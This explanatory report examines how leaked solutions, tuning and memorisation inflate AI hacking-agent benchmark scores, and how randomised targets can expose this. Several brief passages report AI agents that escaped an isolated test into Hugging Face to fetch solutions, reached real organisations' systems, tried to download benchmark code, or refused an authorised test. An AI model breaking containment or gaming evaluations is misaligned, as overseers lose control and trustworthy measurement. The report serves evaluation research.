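Dreadnode's baseline figures can't correct such scores, because most of the shortcuts required the web. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that most of the company's hacking tests run without internet access. An agent in those tests can't look up a write-up, but it may still find a leaked file or remember an answer.

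A tester also needs to check that internet access is off. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a Claude model had reached the internet and broken into real organisations' systems. The prompt had said there was no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing company had left it on. The models mostly took the real systems to be part of the exercise, and they weren't looking for published answers.

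Blocking the internet also prevents legitimate uses. CAISI saw agents go online to install software, read documentation and look up the factors of large numbers in a public database. For its hacking tests, it decided to allow software installation and a short list of approved sites. This blocks most write-ups but keeps some of the resources a real attacker would have.

Cutting a test off from the internet may not stop a capable agent. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Fortune (2026) reports that the models had correctly worked out that Hugging Face held the test's solutions.

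## How much of a score on a public target set carries over to new targets?

An agent that can't look anything up during a test may still have an advantage on a public target set. Its developers may have adjusted it until it did well on those targets, and its model may have learned from published solutions during training. Both are forms of overfitting, in which an agent improves more on known examples than on new ones. Planting a new flag for every run prevents neither, because the weakness and the attack stay the same.

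Detecting tuning requires targets that the agent's developers haven't worked with, and detecting memorisation requires targets that the model didn't see in training. Held-out targets meet both conditions, but they are scarce, and most of the evidence comes from imperfect substitutes.

### Tuning an agent to the XBOW set

XBOW gave outside firms only a list of vulnerability classes and let them design the 104 applications, so Waisman could promise in November 2024 that the tasks had never appeared in a model's training data. That promise covered only the models of the time. XBOW's own agent solved 85% of the tasks, but its developers may already have been tuning it to them, because the company had commissioned the tasks partly as a baseline for improving its product.

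After the release, everyone else could tune their agents to the targets too. ProjectDiscovery, a security company whose agent solved 98 of the 104, now calls the set largely saturated. It also saw some open models identify the XBOW set during testing and try to download its code. Their training data may have included information about the set, although something in the applications could have identified it.

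Tuning can raise a score through luck alone. In the tests by Dhakal and colleagues, the coding agent Codex with GPT-5 solved 70 XBOW tasks in each of two passes, but 22 tasks had a different result the second time. This implies a standard deviation of about √(22/2), or 3.3 tasks, for a single pass. If a developer tried 20 equally good versions of an agent with this much variation and kept the one with the highest score, that score would on average be about 6 tasks above the agent's true level. The developer could detect this gain by rerunning the winning version.

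A rerun doesn't expose the other kind. If a developer reads the failed traces and adds a tool for each weakness the agent missed, the agent will keep its higher score however often it attacks the same 104 applications. Only a test on other applications can show whether it has also improved at attacking those.

Cobalt's *We Scored 99% on AI Pentesting Benchmarks* describes a high score that did not carry over to real applications. Cobalt, which sells penetration tests, tuned a version of its agents to the XBOW set and well-known practice applications such as OWASP Juice Shop. Its staff changed the prompts, the agents' specialisations and their "win conditions" (what the agents treat as success). The tuned version solved 103 of the 104 tasks in the XBOW set. But as its benchmark scores rose, it got worse at testing real applications, and Cobalt shelved it.

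The account is plausible, but Cobalt doesn't give figures for the decline or explain how it was measured. The company also has a commercial interest in the conclusion, since it argues that benchmark scores don't matter and sells a service that combines AI agents with human testers. Its claim that such benchmarks never test whether an agent can get around access controls is wrong, at least for this set. Dhakal and colleagues list 15 XBOW tasks in which a user can reach another user's data by changing an identifier, and 14 that involve gaining extra privileges.

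The new win conditions may also have contributed more to the decline than overfitting to the 104 applications did. An XBOW task ends when the agent finds the flag, while a client wants to hear about every serious weakness. An agent that stops at its first success would do worse on a real application even if its hacking skill hadn't changed. Cobalt could have separated the two explanations by testing the tuned agent on new applications with one flag each. If it did well, the changed goal would be the more likely cause of the decline, and if it did badly, overfitting would be.

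### How much does a specialised scaffold add?

Many hacking agents run a language model inside a scaffold built for security work. MAPTA, for example, divides the work among a coordinator, agents that carry out the attack and a component that validates the result. PentestGPT V2 has 38 tools, a memory and a method for searching through possible lines of attack. Developers often adopt a newer model when they introduce such a scaffold, which makes it hard to tell how much of a high score comes from the scaffold.

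Dhakal and colleagues separated the two by running Codex, which has no special preparation for security work, on the same XBOW tasks. They matched its model as closely as possible to the one used for each published result.

| Model | Codex, average of two passes | Codex, solved in either pass | Specialised system |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 67.3% | 77.9% | MAPTA, 76.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 79.8% | 88.5% | PentestGPT V2, 85.0% |
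| GPT-5.5 | 92.3% | 95.2% | No matching result |

Of the specialised systems, MAPTA leads by 9.6 percentage points, or about ten tasks, and PentestGPT V2 by 5.2, or about five. If each published score comes from a single run and varies as much as Codex's, each lead has a standard deviation of about four tasks from chance alone. MAPTA's lead is therefore probably real on this set, but PentestGPT V2's could be chance. MAPTA also cost less, at $0.21 per task compared with $0.27 for Codex.

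The comparison has other weaknesses. Dhakal and colleagues took the specialised systems' scores from earlier papers instead of rerunning the systems, and the spending limits differed. They also had to repair about 40 of the 104 targets to make them run, so the agents may not have faced exactly the same applications.

Changing the model made a much larger difference than changing the scaffold. Codex gained 25 points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its spending limit also rose from $0.75 to $5 per task, but GPT-5.5 solved 89 of the 104 tasks for $0.75 or less. Adding security advice to the prompt didn't help. With GPT-5, Codex solved 70 tasks in each of two passes with its normal prompt, 64 and 58 with detailed task instructions, and 60 and 68 with a security-focused system prompt.

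A general coding agent, built for writing software, scored within ten points of both specialised systems. This limits how much of the published scores can plausibly come from fitting a scaffold to the XBOW set. It doesn't limit how much could come from memorisation, which would raise the scores of general and specialised agents alike and so wouldn't show up in the gap between them.

Memorisation could account for some of the improvement between models. GPT-5.5 took a median of 54 seconds per task, compared with 165 for GPT-5, and used about a third as many tokens as GPT-5.2. A more skilled model would work faster, but so would one that recognised the application. To tell the two apart, Dhakal and colleagues recommend testing on held-out targets or altered versions of the existing ones.

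### Old contest tasks and live contests

CTFusion, a system built by Lee and colleagues, avoids memorised solutions by entering agents in hacking contests that are still running, before anyone has published a write-up. Registering each agent as a separate team would distort the contest's rankings, and having them all share one account would show each agent which tasks the others had solved. CTFusion therefore places a program between the agents and the contest. The program keeps a separate record for each agent and passes on only the first correct flag for each task.

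Lee and colleagues tested two hacking agents, EnIGMA and D-CIPHER, with three models each. They entered the agents in five contests in July and August 2025 and ran them on 180 tasks from the NYU set, which come from contests between 2017 and 2023. An agent had up to three attempts at each task, with a limit of about $3 per attempt, and passed if any attempt produced the correct flag.

| Model and agent | NYU set | Live contests |
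|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, EnIGMA | 19.4% | 9.7% |
| GPT-4.1, D-CIPHER | 14.4% | 5.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, EnIGMA | 17.2% | 6.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, D-CIPHER | 12.8% | 5.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, EnIGMA | 12.2% | 5.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, D-CIPHER | 10.6% | 5.1% |
| Average | 14.4% | 6.3% |

Every combination of model and agent did about twice as well or better on the old tasks as on the live ones. All three models had training data from 2024 or later, so they could have learned from write-ups of any of the NYU contests. The models ranked in the same order on both sets, but this is weak evidence that a public set is still good for ranking, because the differences on the live tasks were so small that they could easily be chance. The published percentages imply 176 live tasks, on which GPT-4.1 had 26 passes across the two agents, Gemini 22 and Claude 18.

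Two other figures from this study often need correcting. In their survey, He and colleagues say CTFusion detected 71 "memorization events" and found a 29% drop in success after removing them. In all 71, a version of D-CIPHER with web search looked up information during the test rather than recalling it. It copied a published flag in 63 cases and used a write-up in the other eight.

The 29% comes from a separate experiment in which Lee and colleagues reran D-CIPHER on the NYU set with a new instruction to rely on its own reasoning and not use any pre-trained knowledge or direct information about the task. They removed nothing from the results. Solved tasks fell from 26 to 17 with GPT-4.1 and from 23 to 18 with Gemini. The combined total fell by 29%, from 49 to 35 out of 360.

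Lee and colleagues take this as a sign that much of the agent's success came from remembered solutions. However, a model can't necessarily identify which of its ideas come from a write-up, and an instruction to avoid all pre-trained knowledge could also discourage it from using ordinary security knowledge. Changing a prompt can also lower scores for unrelated reasons. In the Codex tests, the detailed security prompt reduced the number of tasks solved in at least one of two passes from 81 to 68, although it contained no instruction to forget anything.

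There was no control using the same instruction in a live contest. If the instruction lowered scores there by a similar proportion, remembered solutions couldn't explain that fall, because none existed.

### Could the live tasks simply be harder?

Lee and colleagues compared the contests' difficulty using weights from CTFtime, a website that ranks contest teams. CTFtime bases the weights on participation, past results and user votes. The NYU contests averaged 31.6 and the live ones 39.6, which suggests that the live contests were somewhat harder.

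The live average depends heavily on two contests, UIUCTF with a weight of 69.4 and SekaiCTF with 55.0. The other three had weights of about 25, below the NYU average. In SekaiCTF, five of the six combinations didn't earn a rank, apparently because they solved nothing. Leaving out its 37 tasks raises the live pass rate from 6.3% to at most 7.8%, still far below 14.4%, so one unusually hard contest can't explain the gap.

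Difficulty could still explain much of it. A contest's weight rates the whole event, and an event that is hard for people to win may include many tasks that are easy for an agent. Scores also depend on the mix of tasks. On the NYU set, the agents solved 27% of miscellaneous tasks but only 5% of forensics tasks, so two contests that are equally hard for people could produce quite different scores.

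The two combinations in the prompt experiment give a rough idea of how much memory might contribute. D-CIPHER with GPT-4.1 and Gemini solved 13.6% of the NYU tasks normally, 9.7% with the new instruction and 5.4% of the live tasks. If the instruction blocked all remembered solutions and had no other effect, memory would account for 3.9 points of the 8.2-point gap between the NYU and live tasks, or a little under half. The rest would come from difficulty, chance or other differences between the contests. Memory's share would be larger if the instruction left some memories in use, and smaller if it also suppressed useful knowledge.

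Memorised flags probably account for a small part of the effect, since the newer models that Benkraouda and colleagues tested couldn't reproduce any NYU flags. A model could still have learned the general method from a write-up, which that test wouldn't detect.

Lee and colleagues call their analysis "suggestive rather than conclusive", which seems right. A better comparison would test a model on editions of a single annual contest from before and after its training data cut-off. The same organisers might keep the difficulty fairly constant, and a sudden drop in score at the cut-off would point to memorisation.

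Live contests are also hard to repeat. Each lasts only a few days, and the researchers couldn't repeat their runs often enough to calculate reliable confidence intervals. Once the contest ends and players publish their solutions, its tasks are no longer new, so a later model can't take the same test under the same conditions.

### Three hundred servers with thirty flaws

Another approach is to build new targets out of known flaws. *The Emergence of Autonomous Penetration Capabilities in Large Language Model-Powered AI Systems* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 300 servers. Each server runs one service with a publicly documented flaw, alongside one or three services with no known flaws. The agent receives only the server's address. It has to find the weak service and open a shell, a connection through which it can run commands on the server. The grader checks for this connection,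 so there is no flag to find or remember.

The weakest model broke into 12.0% of the servers with one extra service and 10.7% of those with three. The best, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, broke into 69.3% and 68.7%. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones would probably do better.

The 300 servers contain only 30 different flaws, because Luo and colleagues put each flaw on ten servers with different combinations of other services. If the extra services make little difference, the variance formula for variants implies that such a test is much closer to 30 independent tasks than to 300. The extra services do seem to make little difference here. Luo and colleagues report that success was 7.3% higher with one extra service than with three, but this is the relative difference between averages across models of about 39% and 36%.

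Their confidence intervals don't account for this. MiniMax M2.1 broke into 27% of the servers with one extra service, and they give an interval of about ±7 percentage points, which matches treating the 150 servers as independent. If the flaw alone determined each result, there would be only 30 independent observations and the interval would be about ±16 points.

The scores are also generous, because a model got credit for a server if any of its three runs there succeeded. A model that scored 69.3% could have succeeded in as few as 23.1% of its runs, if it broke into each credited server only once.

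The agents often used existing attacks on the new servers. Luo and colleagues gave every agent Metasploit, a widely used collection of ready-made attacks. Gemini exploited a flaw in the program Langflow that became public in April 2025, three months after the model's training data ends. Luo and colleagues present this as success against a previously unseen vulnerability. The model wasn't relying on memory of that flaw, but Metasploit already contained the attack. The agent had to identify the service, choose the right attack and set it up correctly. Attackers do this in practice, so the skill is worth measuring, but the result is little evidence of how well the agent would exploit flaws that have no ready-made attack.

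### A university network with 8,000 machines

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2026) had ten security professionals and several AI agents look for weaknesses in a university's real computer science networks, which have about 8,000 machines. Nobody had planted the flaws, so there was no published solution for a model to have learned.

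A participant's score was the sum of points for every valid finding. A critical flaw earned 8 points and a minor one as little as 1, plus more points the harder it was to find and exploit. Confirming a flaw without exploiting it earned fewer points.

The researchers' own system, ARTEMIS, has a supervising model that assigns tasks to other agents and a separate component that checks findings before submitting them. One version, which combined several models, submitted 11 findings, 9 of them valid. It scored 95.2 points and came second overall, behind a professional who scored 111.4.

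The study is especially useful here because it includes several agents with known results on public sets. All four agents in the next table used GPT-5. The XBOW results come from Dhakal and colleagues, and the rest come from Lin and colleagues.

| Agent | Score on a public set | Points on the university network | Valid findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS | Cybench, 48.6% | 53.2 | 6 of 11 |
| CyAgent | Cybench, 45.9% | 19.4 | 4 of 5 |
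| Codex | XBOW, 67.3% | 38.6 | 4 of 7 |
| MAPTA | XBOW, 76.9% | 0 | None |

ARTEMIS and CyAgent scored almost the same on Cybench (the percentages fit a difference of one task in 37), but ARTEMIS scored nearly three times as many points as CyAgent on the real network. MAPTA outscored Codex on XBOW but found nothing on the network because it refused the task.

CyAgent stopped after less than two hours and Codex after less than 20 minutes, while ARTEMIS kept working for the full ten hours that counted. Cybench tasks are short and involve one target, so an agent has little chance to benefit from being able to plan and work for hours. Lin and colleagues similarly attribute the difference to ARTEMIS helping a model organise long work on complex systems, rather than adding to its security knowledge. A score on a practice set can also fail to predict refusals, since a model may accept a contest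 task but turn down a similar request about a real network.

The size of the difference depends on the scoring. ARTEMIS scored 53.2 points to CyAgent's 19.4, but had only six valid findings to CyAgent's four. Lin and colleagues, who also designed ARTEMIS, deliberately rewarded difficult attacks more than a normal penetration test would. They appear to have run each configuration only once, on one network, so a second test could rank the agents differently.

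A real network also has no complete list of flaws. The professionals found 49, most of which only one or two people found, so they probably missed others. The researchers can therefore report how many of an agent's findings were valid, but not what share of the network's flaws it found. They also worked with the university to fix the flaws, so nobody can repeat the test on the same network. The test also took a lot of staff time, because a researcher watched the agents throughout in case they caused damage.

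### Scoring an agent without a complete answer key

*From Controlled to the Wild* (Conde, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) proposes EthiBench, a procedure meant to make realistic tests easier to score and repeat. Testers can apply it to targets of their choice. Most of the team works at Ethiack, a company in the same business.

For each target, experts first write a list of known flaws. The agent attacks the target and reports what it finds, and a language model compares each report with the list. If a report could match several flaws, or several reports could match one flaw, a matching algorithm pairs them so that each flaw counts only once. An agent therefore can't raise its score by reporting the same problem repeatedly.

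The list will usually be incomplete, so a report that matches nothing on it may be a mistake or a real discovery. If a list has 20 flaws and an agent reports ten, seven of them on the list, its precision (the share of its reports that are correct) is 70% and its recall (the share of listed flaws it found) is 35%. If experts then confirm two of the other three reports and add them to the list, the agent's precision rises to 90% and its recall to 9/22, or 41%. The recall of a second agent that found seven of the original flaws but neither of the new ones would fall from 35% to 32% for the same reports.

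Conde and colleagues therefore recommend that experts regularly review the unmatched reports and that testers then recalculate every agent's scores with the updated list. This makes scores fairer, but each score then depends on the version of the list used. It could also favour agents whose reports the experts have already reviewed, because a new agent's discoveries may not be on the list yet. The language model that compares reports with the list can also make mistakes.

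The procedure also recommends running each agent several times and scoring both the average run and all the different flaws found across the runs. The second score is relevant to a client who tests the same system every month. It shouldn't be compared with another agent's average, because combining runs makes results look better, as it does with Codex's two passes.

EthiBench won't stay new on its own, because Conde and colleagues have released their lists of flaws so that others can repeat their work. Developers can now tune their agents to those lists, and models can learn from them. A tester who wants held-out targets has to keep both the targets and the lists private, which makes the results harder for others to check.

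### Finding a flaw and finishing the attack

A low score on any of these tests doesn't show why an agent failed. It may never have noticed the weakness, or it may have made a typing error in the last step. On new targets, an agent that can't find weaknesses will struggle wherever the search is long, while one that makes mistakes at the end may only need more attempts.

In *Watching Agents Work*, presented at a security conference in Las Vegas in 2026, Koyalwar investigated this for ProjectDiscovery by reading agents' traces. The audit used the Argus set, a newer collection of 60 vulnerable web applications. The agents received an application's address and a minimal instruction to hack it.

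Koyalwar first discarded six of the 60 applications as broken, leaving 54. The audit also describes six applications, possibly the same ones, that revealed the flag without any attack. In one, the agent only had to make an ordinary purchase, and in another it only had to request the page /flag. Points gained from such faults don't carry over to other targets. If six of 60 applications give the flag to anyone, an agent that can break into half of the other 54 will score 33 out of 60, or 55%.

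Some applications originally had the opposite fault. In ProjectDiscovery's first version of the set, one automatically installed the latest version of an image-processing program, in which the developers had already fixed the flaw that the agent was supposed to exploit. About nine applications also changed so much during an attack that the next agent would have faced a different task. ProjectDiscovery corrected these problems and reported that its own agent had solved 51 of the 60 applications. The 60 include those Koyalwar later discarded, and the 51 combines the results of four models, each of which attempted only what the previous ones had failed to solve. The first model solved 33 by itself.

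Koyalwar then read 54 failed attempts by hand. (The number of usable applications was also 54.) In 46, the agent had attacked the right flaw but couldn't complete the attack. Only one failed because the agent hadn't found the flaw. One agent worked out the whole attack but didn't encode an ampersand in a web form. Another read the correct server name in a file and then sent 24 requests in a row to a different server.

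*Decoupling Reconnaissance and Exploitation* (2026) reports nearly the opposite from tests of five open-source agents on 50 web vulnerabilities. The agents exploited up to 90% of the vulnerabilities when given accurate information about them, but found only about half on their own.

The two studies used different agents and models, and they measured different things. Koyalwar counted what went wrong in failed attempts, while the other study measured how many of the listed flaws the agents found. The targets probably matter too. An Argus application is small and contains a planted weakness, or a short chain of them, and the agent knows there is something to find. Koyalwar noticed that the models often guessed the type of flaw from the look of a page, with little systematic searching, and were usually right. Such guessing works well when nearly everything unusual in an application is there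 because of the planted flaw.

A network of 8,000 machines has far more places to look for a weakness than a small application does, and most of them don't contain one. An agent's score on Argus or XBOW is therefore better evidence of whether it can exploit a weakness in a small application than of whether it would find one in a large organisation.

Koyalwar believes that high scores on public target sets come more from real progress than from leaked solutions. Koyalwar's evidence is that the agents couldn't see the applications' source code and that every deployment had a new flag. This makes copied flags unlikely, but a model could still have learned the attacks from the working scripts that Argus includes for all 60 applications. To rule that out, a tester would have to change the applications themselves.

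## How can targets be randomised, and what does each change test?

A tester can change almost anything about a target, from the flag to the vulnerability itself. Each change blocks some shortcuts and leaves others open, so the choice depends on which shortcut the tester suspects. A new flag is enough to expose an agent that has memorised the old one, but to check whether an agent has learned a published attack, the tester needs a target on which that attack no longer works.

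### From new secrets to new targets

The table runs from the shallowest change to the deepest.

| Change | Shortcut it blocks | Shortcut it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| New secrets | Submitting a remembered or published flag | Following a published attack to collect the new flag |
| New addresses and ports | Habits and scripts tied to one address | Replaying a known attack at the new address |
| New host roles and layout | A memorised route through the network | Reusing a known attack on each machine |
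| Rewritten code | Recognising a program by its names or wording | Remembering the method that solves it |
| New vulnerability parameters | Pasting in an exact attack from a write-up | Adapting a write-up for the same flaw |
| New vulnerabilities | Using any write-up for the old flaw | Learning which flaws the test's builder tends to plant |
| Targets made after the model was trained | Recalling anything about the target from training | Looking up a solution published since then |

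Suppose the invented spare-parts shop has a search box that is vulnerable to SQL injection. A published attack adds a second query to the shop's own, and the database accepts it only if both return the same number of columns, which is four in the write-up. If the tester changes the flag, the address or the names in the shop's source code, an agent can still paste in the published query and succeed. If the tester changes the shop's query to return seven columns, the database rejects the published one, so an agent that only copies it fails. An agent that understands the technique can find the right number of columns in a few steps.

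Replacing the injection with a different flaw, such as a guessable password-reset link, makes the write-up useless. New flaws usually require an expert, though software can plant some kinds. In *AutoCTF*, Hulin, Davis and colleagues extended a bug-injection system to add exploitable memory errors to programs, aiming to make hacking contests cheap and reusable. Testers can get targets made after a model's training by writing their own or entering live competitions.

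A deep change doesn't include the shallower ones. If the tester plants a new flaw but keeps FLAG{copper-lantern-41}, an agent can still pass with the memorised flag. None of the changes fixes the harness, so an agent can still read a new flag from a leaked file.

Shallow changes give the clearest evidence of a shortcut. Moving the shop to another address makes it no harder to attack, so if the pass rate drops sharply, as it reportedly did for one agent in NetSecGame, there are few explanations other than a shortcut. A new vulnerability tests general skill better, but an agent may do worse on it simply because it is harder to exploit.

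### A generator that can repeat itself

Changing targets by hand is slow and hard to repeat. A generator can make the changes from a seed:

```
make_variant(task, seed):
    random = start a random number generator from seed
    values = use random to draw a flag, port and column count
    target = build(task, values)

    if the reference solution fails on target:
        record the seed as "not solved" and stop
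    if a trivial method finds the flag:
        record the seed as "too easy" and stop

    store the seed, values and software versions
    rebuild target from the same values
    return target
```

The reference solution should attack the target as an agent would and submit what it finds to the real grader. If the generator gives it the new flag, its success doesn't show that the target can be hacked. Testers should then rebuild the target, because the reference attack may have changed it. Storing the seed lets another tester create the same variant later, if the generator and the installed software haven't changed.

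In CVE-Bench 2.0, Zhu and colleagues replaced the hardcoded secrets with run-time ones, in case the hardcoded ones ended up in the training data of new models. Testers can set the seed for the new secrets, but the change helps only if they vary it. If everyone uses the same seed, the secrets will be the same in every run and can leak into training data as the old ones could.

Testers can use Inspect Cyber, an open-source package from the UK's AI Security Institute, to produce several variants of a test. The package encourages them to check that each variant can be solved, and the version of Zhang and colleagues' Cybench that runs on it includes solution variants for this check.

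### Generators built for students

Teachers and contest organisers had to deal with leaked answers long before anyone tested AI agents. The school contest picoCTF, which later supplied the InterCode-CTF tasks, gave teams different versions of ten of its 66 problems in 2014. *Automatic Problem Generation for Capture-the-Flag Competitions*, by Burket, Chapman and colleagues, describes how the organisers made 100 versions of each of the ten and assigned them to teams at random. A generator script took a version number and a seed and produced the problem's files. For most of these problems, the flag depended on a hash of the version number and a secret value, so the grading script could recompute the flag instead of looking it up.

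The organisers could then detect copying. If a team submitted a flag that was wrong for its own version but right for another, it had probably got the flag from someone else. This happened in 1,081 of 127,412 submissions (0.8%), and 460 of the 3,185 teams submitted at least one such flag. After one player posted solutions on YouTube, many teams with other versions submitted that player's flag.

Burket and colleagues acknowledge that new flags don't stop teams from sharing methods. They call problems with new flags or constants "templated", and problems in which the generator changes the task more substantially "synthesised". One prototype created programs that each required an input meeting a different set of conditions. They left synthesised problems out of the contest because they couldn't easily ensure that all versions were equally difficult.

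Even the simpler changes could make one version of a problem much easier than the others. In a problem called ZOR, players had to decrypt a message, and the generator chose the key at random from 256 values. A key of 0 leaves the message unencrypted, and one of the 100 versions had that key. Teams usually submitted about ten wrong answers for every right one, but on this version they submitted more than twice as many right answers as wrong ones. The chance that at least one of 100 versions gets the key 0 is 1 − (255/256)¹⁰⁰, or about 32%.

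Another problem's grader mistakenly removed a final "t" or "d" from submitted flags, so it rejected correct answers for about one version in 13. The organisers had solved several versions of every problem before the contest without noticing the fault. Testing five versions would miss a fault this common about two times in three, since (12/13)⁵ is 0.67. Running a reference solution on all 100 versions would have revealed it. That check would not have caught the ZOR fault, because an unencrypted message is still solvable. The generator above also tries a trivial method for this reason.

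Two years after that paper, Schreuders, Shaw and colleagues (2017), in *Security Scenario Generator (SecGen)*, presented a program that randomises whole machines. They wanted exercises that teachers could reuse, since a fixed one loses most of its value once somebody publishes a solution. A SecGen scenario can specify one flaw that gives a remote attacker a user account and another that lets this user become administrator. The program picks flaws that match, along with settings such as ports and passwords. It can also combine elements, for example by generating a flag, encoding it and placing the result on a badly configured file server.

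SecGen makes all its random choices in a first stage and saves the results in a project folder. A second stage builds the virtual machines from that folder, so keeping the folder works much like keeping a random seed. SecGen supplied the machines for a one-day contest among 59 students from ten British universities, in which no team found all 21 flags.

By 2017 SecGen had more than 100 modules, but only 24 were vulnerabilities. It can produce an enormous number of different machines by varying names, passwords and services, but an agent that had learned one attack for each of the 24 modules would have an attack for every vulnerability in those machines. The number of possible machines is therefore a poor measure of how well such a generator tests an agent's ability to handle unfamiliar flaws.

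### New network layouts

Randomising a network is harder than randomising a single machine, because each attack has to give the attacker the access that the next one needs. For example, if the first flaw only lets the attacker read files and the next attack requires running commands from inside the network, the attacker can't continue.

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RangeFactory*, dealt with this by having AI agents attack 239 vulnerable systems separately and record what each attack needed and what it gave the attacker. Their generator used these records to place compatible systems in a chain of three, surrounded by other machines. Another agent, with access to the recorded attack instructions, then tried to complete the whole chain.

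The researchers compared this method with random combination, using 200 proposed networks for each. When they combined flaws at random, 88.5% of the networks passed a check that their machines and services were working, but only 4% had a demonstrated route to the end. When they used the recorded requirements, 95% passed the check and 60% had a demonstrated route. Even with the better method, a tester who checked only that everything was running would have kept 70 of the 200 networks that might have been impossible to complete.

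A failed check doesn't prove that a network is unsolvable. DeepSeek-V4-Pro carried out the checks, and another model, Kimi-K3, solved 12 of the 150 rejected networks that Jiang and colleagues gave it. The final set is therefore biased towards networks that DeepSeek-V4-Pro could complete with instructions. It also has fewer than 1,148 independent tasks, because its 1,148 networks repeat each of 287 chains of flaws at four network sizes, and all use one of five basic layouts.

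The results at these four sizes show that a change can make a task harder without changing the vulnerabilities. As the number of visible machines rose from about 7 to about 50, Kimi-K3's success rate fell from 60.8% to 50.2%, and its median number of tool calls rose from 104 to 177. The other three models' success rates also fell by about ten percentage points. Each run was limited to one hour, and Kimi-K3's median time rose from 33 to 57 minutes, so part of the fall may come from runs that reached the limit.

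### Sixteen tasks in 24 versions

The largest experiment on rewritten code is by Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues (2026), in *Capture the Flags*. Their program, Evolve-CTF, changes how a task's Python code looks without changing what it does. The same attack therefore works on every version, and the program confirms this by running the task's reference solution. It has seven transformations:

- **Renaming** gives variables, functions and classes new names, made from programming words or random text in several languages.
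- **Extra loops** never run, although their conditions can be complicated enough to hide this.
- **Extra conditionals** are blocks that never run, or error-handling code around existing lines.
- **Extra functions** add nothing to the program, and some have names similar to those of real functions.
- **Extra comments** are either plausible programming remarks or meaningless text.
- **Combined insertions** use all four kinds of extra material, with fewer of each, so that the code is about as long as it would be with one kind.
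- **Obfuscation** uses an outside tool, PyObfuscator, to rename everything, encrypt text strings and compress the code.

Each version has no insertions, one of the four kinds of insertion, or the combination. The researchers made each of these six options with and without renaming, and with and without obfuscation, which gives 6 × 2 × 2 = 24 versions, including the original.

They applied this to 16 tasks, 14 from InterCode-CTF and two from Cybench. They tested nine models released between June and December 2025, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, and ran four of them again with a high reasoning setting, for a total of 13 configurations. Each configuration attempted every version of each task five times, for 1,040 attempts per transformation and 24,960 overall. An attempt ended after 200,000 tokens or three wrong flags, and the InterCode tasks also had a limit of 50 messages.

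The agent can solve three of the 16 tasks just by running the supplied script and perhaps typing in a password, however unreadable the code is. Including these tasks makes the effect look smaller, so the last column estimates the success rate on the other 13, assuming the agents always solved these three.

| Version | Success on all 16 tasks | Estimate for the other 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.0% | 98% |
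| Renaming | 97.3% | 97% |
| Extra comments | 97.0% | 96% |
| Renaming and extra comments | 96.1% | 95% |
| Extra conditionals | 95.1% | 94% |
| Extra functions | 94.3% | 93% |
| Extra loops | 88.5% | 86% |
| Combined insertions | 64.0% | 56% |
| Renaming and combined insertions | 55.7% | 45% |
| Obfuscation | 28.4% | 12% |

Renaming and comments made almost no difference, separately or together. Combining different kinds of insertion had a much larger effect than using any one kind, even though the amount of added code was similar. Making other changes before obfuscation had little further effect. The lowest success rate for any version was 22.9%. High reasoning settings had little effect on success.

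### Do the falls show memorisation or harder tasks?

Most of the evidence suggests that agents did worse because the transformations made the tasks harder. The transformations don't change the flag, so a model that remembered it could submit it for any version, even one with unreadable code. Under obfuscation, agents solved only about 12% of the 13 less trivial tasks, so memorised flags can explain few of the original passes unless models tend to hold back flags they remember. An agent that recognised tasks by their variable names should have done worse after renaming, but renaming alone lowered success by only 0.7 percentage points.

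The traces also show agents working harder rather than confidently giving wrong answers. Agents reached the token limit in 97.9% of failed attempts and submitted three wrong flags in only 1.1%. With combined insertions, total commands nearly doubled, from 4,440 to 8,776, and agents relied much more on text searches. One agent searched the code for functions that convert between text and numbers, which are common in cryptography tasks, and then read the surrounding lines.

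To get past obfuscation, an agent usually had to realise that the code was compressed and write a script to unpack it. In one failed attempt, a syntax error in that script led the agent to try several other approaches, and by the time it wrote a working script, it had too few tokens left to finish. Honarvar and colleagues acknowledge that a larger token limit might have changed that result.

Renaming did more harm when the code was already cluttered. Adding it to combined insertions lowered success by 8.3 points. Meaningful names probably help an agent find the few relevant lines, so greater difficulty can explain this effect too.

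Memory could still have contributed. A model might know from a write-up which method solves the task but fail to find the necessary numbers among the added code. To measure this, a tester could apply the same transformations to comparable tasks written after the model's training and calculate:

effect of familiarity = fall on public tasks − fall on new tasks

In the Evolve-CTF experiment, combined insertions lowered success on the public tasks by 34 points, but there were no new tasks to compare. If the insertions also lowered success on new tasks by 34 points, the added difficulty would explain the whole fall. If they lowered it by only 10 points there, the other 24 would suggest that agents had benefited from knowing the public versions. Benkraouda and colleagues warn that simply comparing old and new tasks can confuse memorisation with difficulty. Comparing each task with its own variant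 reduces this problem, though the two sets of tasks still need to be similar.

Testers can also separate the explanations by helping the agent with whatever they have added. *VAST* (Wan, 2026) did this with web applications. It can require extra business steps, such as creating a record and amending a draft, before the vulnerable request becomes available. DeepSeek-V4-Pro exploited seven of nine flaws without these steps and none with the full set.

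In a larger test, three models passed 12 of 90 attempts when they had only the application's own description of its functions. When the prompt explained the extra steps, they passed 76 of 90. The models could evidently exploit most of the flaws, so the extra steps had been the main obstacle. An equivalent test for Evolve-CTF would give the agent a script that unpacks the obfuscated code.

The choice of tasks also limits what the Evolve-CTF results show. Honarvar and colleagues started with 38 Python tasks and kept those that leading models could already solve reliably. Only two of the 18 from Cybench qualified, against 19 of the 20 from InterCode-CTF. They then dropped five that they couldn't rewrite or check automatically. This selection was reasonable, because rewriting a task that no model can solve would reveal nothing. But the success rate on the originals was 98%, so the changes could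 hardly do anything except lower it. The results may not apply to harder tasks, and newer models may cope better with obfuscation.

### Variants that only look different

Generators make it easy to report large numbers of targets, but Wan warns that cosmetic rewrites "can inflate apparent diversity". For example, turning the spare-parts shop into a pharmacy with the same flaw adds a target but no new kind of vulnerability.

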